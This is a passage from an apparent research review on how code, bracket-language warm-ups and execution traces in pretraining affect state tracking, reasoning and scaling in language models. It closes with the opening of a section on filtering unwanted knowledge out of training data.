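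At 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the warm-up raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 0.8, 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points. A control warm-up on ordinary text changed the average by between −0.2 and +0.4 points. The gain did not fade with longer training. On one mixture, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens with the warm-up, and 62.0 after 84 billion tokens without it. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was smaller, about 0.6 points, but positive in all four measurements.

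Results on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one, offer little support for the idea that training on brackets teaches grammar. Scores rose in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and mixture, but only one rise was larger than the variation between checkpoints. After 100 billion tokens of web text, the model with a warm-up scored 15.5 points lower on BLiMP than the model without one, although its benchmark average was 1.6 points higher.

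Results were more promising on a retrieval test that presents a list of nouns twice. A model that can look back at the first list will predict the second one better. The bracket warm-up lowered the loss in all 12 combinations, clearly in seven. The largest benchmark gains also came on tests that depend on an earlier passage, such as predicting the passage's final word. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the warm-up improves long-range retrieval, since matching a closing bracket requires finding its partner among many earlier symbols.

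They then compared four warm-ups at 3 billion parameters, averaging the results over the mixtures. The "labelled brackets" have extra markers that show which pairs belong together.

| Warm-up | Benchmark average | BLiMP | Retrieval loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Labelled brackets | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
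| Removing duplicates | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that training on removing duplicates fails because the model only has to remember which symbols it has seen, not where they were. But the model also has to list the distinct symbols in their original order, which seems to require finding its place in the input. Jiang and colleagues found the same task among their three most useful for ordinary text. They used at most 20 million tokens of short sequences, about a fiftieth of what Yamaguchi and colleagues used, and found that too much training on the task reduced the benefit. Yamaguchi and colleagues' poor result may therefore be due to too much training.

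The benefit also depended on the later data. On the Marin mixture, which is 93% web text, the gain at 3 billion parameters was 1.9 points. It was 2.0 when the researchers raised the share of mathematics from 1.3% to 17%, but only 0.2 when they removed web text and left only code and mathematics. This could mean that models already learn from a code-heavy mixture what they would learn from the brackets. But the ten benchmarks are in English, and a model trained without web text may do too badly on them to show a benefit. Jiang and colleagues, who measured success on code itself, found clear gains after training on only code.

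The share of code in the realistic mixtures did not predict the gain from training on brackets first. For models with 3 billion parameters, the gain was 1.3 points with web text alone, zero with a mixture containing 7% code, and 1.8 points with one containing 12%. If models learned the same operations from code and brackets, the gain should have shrunk as the share of code rose.

### How much results vary between runs

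Most of these experiments used few random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting weights and often the order of its data. Shinnick and colleagues pretrained their smaller model three times and the larger one once. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most of their combinations once, but they repeated one at 3 billion parameters with three seeds and found gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

Smaller runs can be much less reliable. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) trained models on bracket languages before training them on English and five other European languages. For their smallest models, they combined four bracket languages with two tokenizers and trained every version with three seeds.

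| Later language | Gain with all three seeds | Mixed results | Loss with all three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 of 8 versions | 1 | 0 |
| Five other languages | 13 of 40 versions | 21 | 6 |

The English results support earlier findings, but in the other languages the same recipe often helped with one seed and hurt with another. The tokenizer also mattered, perhaps because one tokenizer split the numbers that stood for brackets into separate digits. With the other tokenizer, training first on nested brackets of 128 types helped in all six languages. These models trained on only about 655 million tokens, so the results may apply more to the start of training than to a finished model.

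### Sequential composition or long-range retrieval

Shinnick and colleagues attribute the gains from stack data to sequential composition, which means using one step's result in the next. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the gains from brackets to retrieving information from far back in the text. Both could be right, since they used different warm-ups and tests. But answering a multi-hop question takes several retrievals in a row, so improving either skill could help a model do it.

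Better retrieval could even produce large gains on long chains by itself. If a model gets each lookup right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets a chain of k lookups right with probability

pᵏ

Raising p, the accuracy of a single lookup, from 0.95 to 0.99 raises accuracy on four lookups from 81% to 96%. On the artificial task, the stack warm-up sped up learning of single steps as well as longer chains, so more reliable lookups may explain some of its effect.

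The results across question types suggest that the stack data helps with composition rather than with finding distant facts. Questions that compare two films also require finding two distant facts, but the stack data did not consistently help with them. This evidence is limited because a comparison often has only two possible answers, so a small model can guess.

The retrieval account has more serious gaps. Across the 12 combinations Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, gains in retrieval and gains on benchmarks correlate at only about 0.2. In one of the three repeated runs, retrieval got slightly worse while the benchmark average rose by the usual 1.9 points. Their retrieval score also averages the loss over the whole passage, including the first list, where there is nothing to look up. In the tiny models of Jiang and colleagues, training on nested brackets greatly improved retrieval, but training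 on overlapping brackets, which Yamaguchi and colleagues mainly used, barely helped.

An experiment could test whether the warm-up improves retrieval or composition by varying the number of steps and the distance between facts independently. Researchers would give matched models a warm-up on a stack, a queue, overlapping brackets or ordinary text, then train them all on the same mixture. They would then place linked facts next to each other or thousands of tokens apart and ask questions that take one to eight steps, without letting the models write out their reasoning. If the warm-up improves retrieval, single lookups should become more accurate, especially at long distances, and accuracy on a chain of k steps should be pᵏ, where p is the accuracy of a single lookup. If it improves composition, the model should do better on chains of two or more steps than another model with the same single-step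 accuracy, even when the facts are adjacent.

Such a test should also include a version that uses a few examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on thousands of questions can teach a model to chain facts regardless of what it learned earlier. This version would probably require models with more than 360 million parameters. Researchers could also replace the intermediate symbol with another in the model's activations and check that the answer changes to match.

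## How code training improves the tracking of changing states

State tracking means keeping an up-to-date record of variables or objects as a sequence of operations changes them. The stack task is a very simple case, while following a program or a story about moving objects is more complex. Researchers usually call the task entity tracking when it involves things described in ordinary language.

### Why programs reward state tracking

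Consider a program with four lines:

```
x = 3
y = x + 4
x = y - 5
print(x + y)
```

| After this line | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| `x = 3` | 3 | not set |
| `y = x + 4` | 3 | 7 |
| `x = y - 5` | 2 | 7 |

The last line prints 9, which appears nowhere in the program. A model that missed the change to x would predict 10 (3 + 7). If the training text includes the output, that mistake adds to the loss.

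Source files rarely contain their output, but notebooks, tests and pasted terminal sessions often do. Even without the output, the program's state limits what a programmer can sensibly write next. For example, a program that has closed a file has to reopen it before reading from it.

Understanding a story can also require tracking changing states. Suppose a key is in Box A and a map is in Box B. Someone removes the key, moves the map to Box A, and puts a coat in Box B. Box A now contains the map, but a model that relied on the objects' starting positions would say it contains the key.

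### Base models and their code-trained versions

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested whether training on code improves entity tracking in English by comparing open models with versions further trained on code.

Each test describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects. After seeing two solved examples, the model must state what each box contains at the end, without writing out the contents after each operation. The researchers grouped the results by how many operations affected a box, because a model can get an unchanged box right by copying its contents from the first sentence. They also compared the models with a baseline that guesses among the objects mentioned with the box.

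| Base model | Code version | Parameters | Effect of code training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Code Llama | 7 billion | Small gain, mostly on boxes with no changes or one |
| Llama 2 | Code Llama | 13 and 70 billion | Consistent gain on changed boxes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-Coder | 7 billion | Consistent gain on changed boxes |
| Gemma | CodeGemma | 8 billion | Small gain on boxes with one or two changes |

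Neither of the smallest Llama models beat the guessing baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. Kim and colleagues suggest that model size and the amount of code both matter. DeepSeek-Coder was trained on an extra 2 trillion tokens, compared with 500 billion for Code Llama.

Further training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit. Llemma, which is Code Llama trained further on mathematics, scored 47.9% on changed boxes at 34 billion parameters, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama. DeepSeek-Math scored about the same as DeepSeek-Coder, and a version of Mistral fine-tuned on mathematics usually did worse than the original. These results are weak evidence that mathematics helps less than code, because some of the mathematics datasets were far smaller and both Llemma and DeepSeek-Math started from models already trained heavily on code.

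The code comparison also can't separate the effect of code from that of extra training, because the code versions had more training in total and no base model received the same amount of extra ordinary text. Muennighoff and colleagues kept total training fixed in their bAbI experiment, and adding Python still greatly improved answers about where people and objects were.

The boxes task also requires less sequential computation than it seems to. Each operation names the objects it affects, so a model can locate an object by finding its last mention, without updating a record 12 times. Code training could improve this kind of lookup without increasing the number of sequential steps a model can carry out internally.

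These models date from 2023 and 2024, and base models have since trained on much more code, so adding still more would probably make less difference to a current model. Researchers have recently turned to studying the mechanisms behind state tracking and to training models on records of running programs. Newer tests include the one in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026).

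### Circuits for looking up and updating

To answer a question about a box, a model has to connect the box with its contents, which researchers call binding. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how Llama-7B does this. Their prompts describe seven boxes, with sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and end with "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that work in four stages:

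1. At the first mention of Box F, some heads appear to gather information about the sentence it is in.
2. At the second mention, other heads use this to work out the position of the matching object in the text.
3. A third group carries that position to the last word of the prompt.
4. A final group attends to that position and retrieves "apple".

For most of this process, the model passes along the location of the answer rather than the answer itself. The researchers then ran the same 72 heads, with all others disabled, in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B.

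| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit accounts for most of the fine-tuned models' performance. The two arithmetic models had larger circuits, with 175 heads, but these included nearly all the original heads, and the additional heads had the same functions. Llama-7B performed as well as an arithmetic model when the researchers copied in the output of that model's final group of heads. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

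No objects move in their prompts, though, so the circuit explains how the model looks up a box's contents but not how it updates them. This may be why FLoat did much worse in the tests by Kim and colleagues. It scored 5.9% on changed boxes, compared with 4.3% for Llama-7B, and 89.3% on unchanged boxes, compared with 97.9%.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied state updating directly by fine-tuning small models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The model had to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement without seeing its earlier answers, so it could not rely on written intermediate states. Unlike in the boxes task, finding an object's last mention does not help, because where the object ends up depends on where the earlier rearrangements put it.

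The models learned to track the rearrangements by combining neighbouring operations. In arithmetic, for example, adding 4 and then subtracting 5 is the same as subtracting 1, whatever the starting number. One layer can merge the operations into pairs, the next can merge the pairs into fours, and seven layers can cover 2⁷ = 128 operations. The more obvious method, applying one rearrangement per layer, would run out of layers after about a dozen steps in Pythia-160M, the 12-layer model used in most of the experiments.

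Some models used this method throughout. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, then merged operations to find the rest of the answer. The second method generally worked less well on long sequences. The researchers found no evidence that any model simulated the sequence step by step. They based these conclusions on probes and on replacing activations, and they caution that the real mechanisms are probably more complicated.

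Earlier training affected which method a model learned. Pythia models that had trained on ordinary text tended to merge throughout, while untrained ones tended to start with the odd-or-even check. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, with or without that earlier training. A short preliminary task could also steer a model towards either method.

The two studies suggest that further training can strengthen an existing lookup circuit, and that training on a new updating task can produce different mechanisms depending on the model's earlier training. Neither study compared a base model with its code-trained version, so they don't show what code training changed inside a model like Code Llama. Li and colleagues also leave open whether models use these mechanisms to follow events in ordinary language.

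### Training on records of running programs

A model trained on ordinary code has to infer what happens when the code runs. An execution trace records this by listing each line as it runs, along with the values of the variables. Training on traces therefore gives a model explicit practice in state tracking.

In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) traced about 300,000 Python functions and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the traces. They tested it on the part of CruxEval in which the model must predict a function's output. The table compares models trained to write different numbers of intermediate states.

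| Method | Average steps to the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Give the output directly | 1 | 49.3% |
| Jump ahead by up to ten lines at a time | 2.9 | 60.8% |
| Rewrite the current state after each line | 8.3 | 73.3% |
| Write a running list of changes | 11.8 | 79.7% |

Writing out the state made a large difference. In one test with a binary counter, the model that rewrote the current state made 14,055 correct predictions in a row. There is some evidence that the model that could jump ahead tracked the state without writing it out. Over jumps of one to ten lines, it identified the next line to run 95.1% of the time and the variables 66.8% of the time, compared with 99.5% and 97.7% for the model that moved one line at a time.

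A separate experiment tested whether traces help with other tasks. Making them 10% of a fine-tuning mixture raised the CruxEval output score only from 36.4% to 38.8%, while the same amount of training on giving outputs directly raised it to 41.8%. Gains in writing code and in school mathematics were at most about two percentage points.

Meta used traces on a much larger scale to train the Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters (Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025, *CWM*). Its 5 trillion tokens of mid-training included traces of more than 120 million functions and 75 million plain-language accounts of programs running. In an ablation with models of 8 billion parameters, adding traces raised the CruxEval output score from 44.6% to 73.9%. However, a model trained on traces can write one before it answers, so this gain alone does not show better tracking inside the network.

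The results for the full model separate answers with and without written steps.

| How the full model answers | CruxEval output score |
|---|---|
| Output only, in trace format | 58.1% |
| Output only, ordinary prompt | 66.6% |
| Complete trace | 87.7% |
| Ordinary written reasoning | 94.3% |

Without written steps, the model scores 66.6% on these short functions, and the trace format makes it less accurate. Copet and colleagues also report a score of 83.4% on the same test "without any reasoning", compared with 72.5% for Qwen3-32B. The two scores for the model are hard to reconcile, and the prompt behind the higher one may have let the models work through the function before answering. On another test, the models had to decide whether a program always stops and, if not, give an input that makes it run forever. CWM scored 37% when it answered directly, less than the 50% it would have got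 by always saying that the program stops. With written reasoning, it scored 94%.

Training on traces clearly improves tracking when a model writes down the state. The evidence that it improves tracking without written steps is much weaker. The one direct comparison shows a small gain, and there is no matching model of the same size, trained without traces, to compare with CWM.

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) shows that writing down the state also changes the problem. In its test, each command reassigns five variables at once, and CWM writes their new values before moving on. On its own, CWM did very badly beyond 64 commands. Most failures began when it wrote the wrong next command, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct command each time, CWM still got 90% of the final states right after 128 commands. If errors are independent and never cancel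 out, each update was about 99.9% accurate. But as with any written reasoning, each update starts from a result already in the text.

CWM solved all 70 problems that chained five operations on numbers, lists and similar data, but only 25% of the problems in which the operations changed strings of text. Rahmani attributes the difference to tokenization, because the same characters can become different tokens depending on the surrounding text.

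### Which pretraining documents influence reasoning

A different approach starts from a model's answer and looks for the training documents that made it more likely. The most direct way would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare the results, but this is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect instead in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a method called influence functions:

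influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the loss on the document. The gradient ∇f gives the direction of weight changes that would make the answer more likely, and −∇L gives the direction in which training on the document would push the weights. If the two directions are similar, the document has a positive influence. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the current weights, and it corrects for some weight changes raising that loss more than others. H is too large to compute exactly for these models, so the researchers approximated it.

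They applied this to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents sampled from the models' pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and simple equations.

For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, they contained it 7% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger one. The influential documents for reasoning questions tended to show how to solve that type of problem. For example, the top 100 documents included a formula or a program for calculating a slope for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one.

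Stack Exchange documents appeared about ten times as often as chance would predict among the documents most influential for reasoning, and other code appeared about twice as often. But code was similarly over-represented at the other end of the ranking, among documents that made the answers less likely. This fits the mixed results of the ablations better than a simple benefit from all code would. The researchers don't know which features of code make it helpful or harmful.

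The models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores cover the whole written answer, so these results concern written reasoning. The scores are also computed using only the MLP weights, with attention treated as fixed. The lookup circuit found by Prakash and colleagues consists of attention heads, so this analysis could miss documents that helped build such a circuit.

### How far tracking is from planning

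In state tracking, the operations are given and the model works out their result. If sₜ is the state after step t and aₜ is the operation at that step, then

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

In planning, the model is given a goal and has to choose the operations that lead to it. Kim and colleagues describe entity tracking as important for planning because a planner needs some form of tracking to predict where its choices lead, but it also needs a way to choose between operations.

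Planning a sequence of moves can be much harder than following one. Suppose seven objects are spread over seven boxes, and each move takes one object to a different box. There are always 7 × 6 = 42 possible moves. Following a given list of five moves takes five updates, while a planner has 42⁵, or about 131 million, lists to choose from. A good planner would not try them all, but skill at following a list doesn't help it decide which ones to consider.

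A model can also keep a perfect record of what has happened without latent planning, which requires representing something it will write later. Even CWM's errors in choosing the next command were not planning failures, because the program had already determined what came next.

The ablation by Copet and colleagues provides some evidence that state tracking and planning can improve separately. Adding traces raised the CruxEval output score by 29 points but left the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, at about 18%. The researchers then added records of a software agent choosing actions and seeing their results. Bug fixing rose to 22.1%, while the CruxEval score hardly changed. However, the agent records closely resembled the bug-fixing test, so the gain may reflect practice at that kind of task more than a general ability to plan.

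## How the effects change with model size and training budget

Copet and colleagues compared data mixtures using models with 8 billion parameters, although their final model has 32 billion. Developers commonly test mixtures on smaller models because training a full-size model on every candidate would cost too much. This works only if the best mixture for a small model is also close to the best for a large one.

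### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to a series of small training runs and use to predict the results of larger ones. A common form gives the loss L of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training set grow, but by a smaller amount with each doubling. If α is 0.3, doubling the number of parameters reduces the second term by about 19% of its current value.

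Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model trains on fewer tokens. With 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a model with 100 million parameters can train on 10 billion tokens, and one with 400 million parameters can train on 2.5 billion. The compute-optimal size is the size with the lowest loss for the budget.

The constants in a scaling curve apply to one data mixture and one test, and the curves for two mixtures can cross. Suppose one mixture gives an error rate of 60%, which falls by 5 points with each tenfold increase in compute, while another starts at 64% and falls by 8. The first mixture still has the lower error rate after one tenfold increase (55% versus 56%), but the second has the lower rate after two (48% versus 50%). A developer who tested only the two smaller budgets would pick the wrong mixture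 for the largest.

It is also unclear whether a model needs a certain share of code or a certain number of code tokens. Reasoning scores in the small models of Aryabumi and colleagues peaked at 25% code, which was 50 billion tokens out of 200 billion. Beam would need about 6 trillion tokens of code to match that share, but only about 0.2% of its training data to match the number of tokens. An experiment with a single training budget can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

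### Parameters for facts, tokens for code

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* whether the best balance of parameters and data depends on the skill. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. Their main training mixture was 58.4% documents rich in facts, 19.9% documents containing code and 21.7% other material.

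The researchers measured how well each model predicted the correct answers in nine sets of factual questions and ten sets of programming tasks. For each skill and training budget, they plotted the models' loss on these answers against model size and fitted a parabola, whose lowest point gives the best size. They formed their hypotheses using about half of the test sets and checked those hypotheses on the rest.

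The best model for factual questions was larger than the general optimum and trained on fewer tokens, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more. The general optimum came from Meta's published scaling law for Llama 3, but the contrast between facts and code doesn't depend on it. Aryabumi and colleagues' larger models likewise gained far more in knowledge than in reasoning.

The difference might simply reflect how much of each kind of data the mixture contained. To check, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from 11% to more than 80%, and the share of factual documents from 22% to 85%. They trained 16 models for each mixture, all at the smallest compute budget. Adding code lowered the loss on programming tasks more than moving to the next compute budget did with the original mixture. It also raised the best model size for those tasks. But when the two kinds of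 data had equal shares, the best model size was still larger for factual questions than for programming tasks. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, so a model needs more capacity to memorise them.

At the smallest training budget, the best model size for a given skill varied by almost 50% between data mixtures and by more than 30% between validation sets, the held-out texts on which developers measure loss. (The paper's abstract attributes the 50% to validation sets, but its introduction gives the two figures separately.) At the three largest budgets, the difference still exceeded 10%.

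Training data can indirectly affect a model's depth, because a developer who changes the number of parameters to suit the data will usually change the number of layers too. The effect is probably small. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth tends to grow with the fourth root of the parameter count, and by that trend a model with 50% more parameters would be only about 11% deeper.

The paper's subtitle contrasts knowledge with reasoning, but the researchers used code as a stand-in for reasoning, so the results do not show how many parameters a model needs for multi-step reasoning in English, with or without written steps. Developers also usually train on more than the compute-optimal amount of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that frontier models are trained on up to 100 times that amount, because a smaller model trained for longer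 is cheaper to run.

### Pooling existing models

Researchers can also study larger models by using ones that developers have already trained. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's size, training tokens, architecture and documented data sources, then used regression to predict its scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding architecture and data to size and token count improved the predictions by 3% to 28% in relative terms, depending on the benchmark.

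Many developers had published little about their training mixtures, so the researchers also estimated them from text the models generated. They prompted each model with only a start-of-text marker, collected 5,000 to 10,000 samples, and had a language model sort these by type. The share of web text in the samples correlated at 0.92 with the real share in the training data. That makes it a useful proxy, but the correlation does not show how well the method recovers the share of code.

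Liu and colleagues place the trade-off between language tasks and code tasks at 15% to 25% code. Because that range balances two kinds of task, it may not be the best share for reasoning in English. It agrees fairly well with the 25% peak that Aryabumi and colleagues found, but Petty and colleagues found that arithmetic scores peaked at a higher share.

The regression cannot show that code caused the differences in scores, because developers were adding code during the same years in which they were improving their filters, optimisers and architectures. Patel and Han estimated how much those other improvements matter by training small models with each year's public model recipe on each year's public data. From 2019 to 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 and 2025 datasets were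 both web text, so much of the gain from data may have had nothing to do with code. In a regression that accounts for size and token count but not for the quality of the filtering, some of that gain could easily appear as an effect of code.

Many of the 92 models also belong to families that share a training recipe, so they provide less independent evidence than 92 unrelated models would. The sample leaves out mixture-of-experts models and everything released after 2024. Still, it includes models larger than any used in a controlled ablation of code. The two methods did not give very different answers, so there is less reason to worry about the small experiments.

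### When small models point the wrong way

*The Magic Correlations* tests the same nine data mixtures on models with 240 million parameters, trained on 12 billion tokens, and models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 52 billion tokens. The clearest reversal came from replacing an ordinary web collection with pages selected for educational value. This raised accuracy on judging whether one sentence follows from another by 5.0 points in the small models but lowered it by 4.4 points in the larger ones. On science questions, the educational pages improved accuracy at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points.

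The paper warns against extrapolating from small models and recommends testing mixtures at several model sizes before a full training run. The reversal may be partly chance, since models this small often do little better than guessing on such tests, and one of the four tests in that category, CB, has only 56 validation questions. But even an unreliable result is a problem for a developer who has to choose a mixture from small runs.

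Across these mixtures, models trained on more code scored lower on HellaSwag, which is largely about physical activities, but somewhat higher on SocialIQA. Three levels of code (25%, 35% and 45%) establish very little about the best share. No model was trained without code, so the results can't show whether code helps at all, and a peak below 25% or above 45% would not appear in them. The share of web text also varied, between 25% and 65%, so HellaSwag scores may have fallen because the models were trained on less of it. The curated part of the mixture also included GitHub and Stack Exchange, so the true share of code was higher than the stated percentages.

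Fine-tuning also changed the ranking of mixtures. At 1 billion parameters, the correlation between a mixture's accuracy before and after fine-tuning averaged about 0.6 across benchmarks, so accuracy before fine-tuning explained only about a third of the variation in accuracy afterward.

Patel and Han suggest that data choices might matter less in large models because a large model may have room for nearly everything, while in a small one poor data displaces something useful. Their own models were small, so they did not test this. If they are right, the loss of factual knowledge that Aryabumi and colleagues saw at high shares of code could be milder in a frontier model, which would let developers use more code than experiments on small models would support. Data scarcity could still make these choices matter more, because a developer who selects data too strictly has to repeat it many times.

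### Loss at the frontier

Developers of the largest models publish almost no ablations, but in November 2026 OpenAI released a record of its base models' loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on very large amounts of data, and proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' progress and setting shared safety standards.

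The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. Under the scaling law above, the loss would fall more and more slowly if compute grew steadily.

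OpenAI has found that its base models reason better without a chain of thought as their perplexity falls, so the acceleration may also mean faster growth in unwritten reasoning. It is hard to say how much faster, partly because of doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If a new tokenizer makes each token 10% longer on average, a model that predicts the same text equally well will have a loss per token about 10% higher. This could hide real progress before 2026, but it would not explain an acceleration years later. The held-out set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

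Loss also does not reflect any training done after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

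### Why loss on code does not identify its cause

The recent fall in OpenAI's loss, which it measures on code, may come from training on more code. In the smallest models of Roberts and colleagues, adding code lowered the loss on code by more than a step up in compute did. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions tuning the share of code in the mixture as one likely source of future gains. But a larger model, a longer run, a better optimiser or cleaner web text could also lower the loss on code, and OpenAI has published neither the mixtures nor the compute behind these models. Raschka would like to see the same curve plotted against compute, which would at least separate greater efficiency from greater use of compute.

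Another explanation doesn't involve the mixture. According to a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. gw treats this as the default hypothesis but doesn't claim to have proved it. It fits the timing and Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

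Loss on code does not determine loss on other material. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a report from the coding-model company Magic, compares base models on three kinds of held-out text. It gives loss in bits per byte, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable.

| Base model | Private code | Research papers | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic's model, about 10²³ operations | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
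| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |

The first three models have almost the same loss on code and on papers. On mathematics, Nemotron's loss is 0.059 lower than DeepSeek's, which is about as much as Magic gained on the same problems by using ten times the compute. Their data mixtures may explain the gap, but so may other differences between the models. Reporting only the loss on code would hide this gap. Publishing separate losses for code, mathematics and ordinary prose would help outsiders judge whether progress on code extends to other kinds of text, although only an ablation could show which data was responsible.

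### The distance between ablations and current models

Most ablations of code have used models with 5 billion parameters or fewer. Some experiments on other kinds of data have used larger models. For example, Akter and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models with and without reasoning data. The table compares the estimated training compute (6 × parameters × training tokens) of several experiments with that of the largest Llama 3 model, which is more than two years old.

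| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues, tests of different mixtures | Varied | Varied | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| *The Magic Correlations*, larger models | 1 billion | 52 billion | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Petty and colleagues, longest runs | 374 million | 264 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Aryabumi and colleagues, smaller models | 470 million | 400 billion | 1 × 10²¹ |
| Akter and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 5 × 10²² |
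| Llama 3, largest model | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ |

Llama 3 took more than 30,000 times as much compute to train as the smaller models of Aryabumi and colleagues. Extrapolating that far would be risky even if the effects changed smoothly with size, and some do not. Liu and colleagues found that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, seem to fall and then rise as models grow. The few trends researchers have measured also differ in direction. The benefit of training on brackets first was smaller at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion, while latent planning became stronger with size.

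Because planning grows with model size, small models are poorly suited to testing what code contributes to it. The smallest models that Hanna and Ameisen tested never chose "an" to suit a later word. If researchers trained models of 470 million parameters with and without code and gave them this test, both would probably fail. The result would look like evidence that code has no effect on planning, even if code made a large difference in models big enough to plan.

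## What filtering training data has removed from models

Researchers have mostly used filtering to remove factual knowledge, such as medicine or the biology of dangerous viruses, because simple tests can measure it in models with a few billion parameters.

### How a filter works

A filter relies on a classifier, a program that scores how likely each piece of text is to concern the unwanted subject. The developer sets a threshold and removes everything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold removes more unwanted text but also more useful text.

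Suppose a collection has a million documents and 10,000 of them are unwanted. The table gives invented but plausible results for two thresholds.

| Threshold | Unwanted removed | Unwanted left in | Useful removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 |
| 0.2 | 9,900 | 100 | 79,200 |

The lower threshold leaves a tenth as much unwanted text as the higher one but removes four times as much useful text. Because unwanted documents are rare, most of what the filter removes at either threshold is harmless.

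Filtering whole documents can also be too coarse, because the filter must either keep an unwanted phrase or discard the entire document containing it. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from short French phrases in English documents.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

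### Filtering medicine token by token

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous subjects that their models were too small to learn. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text.

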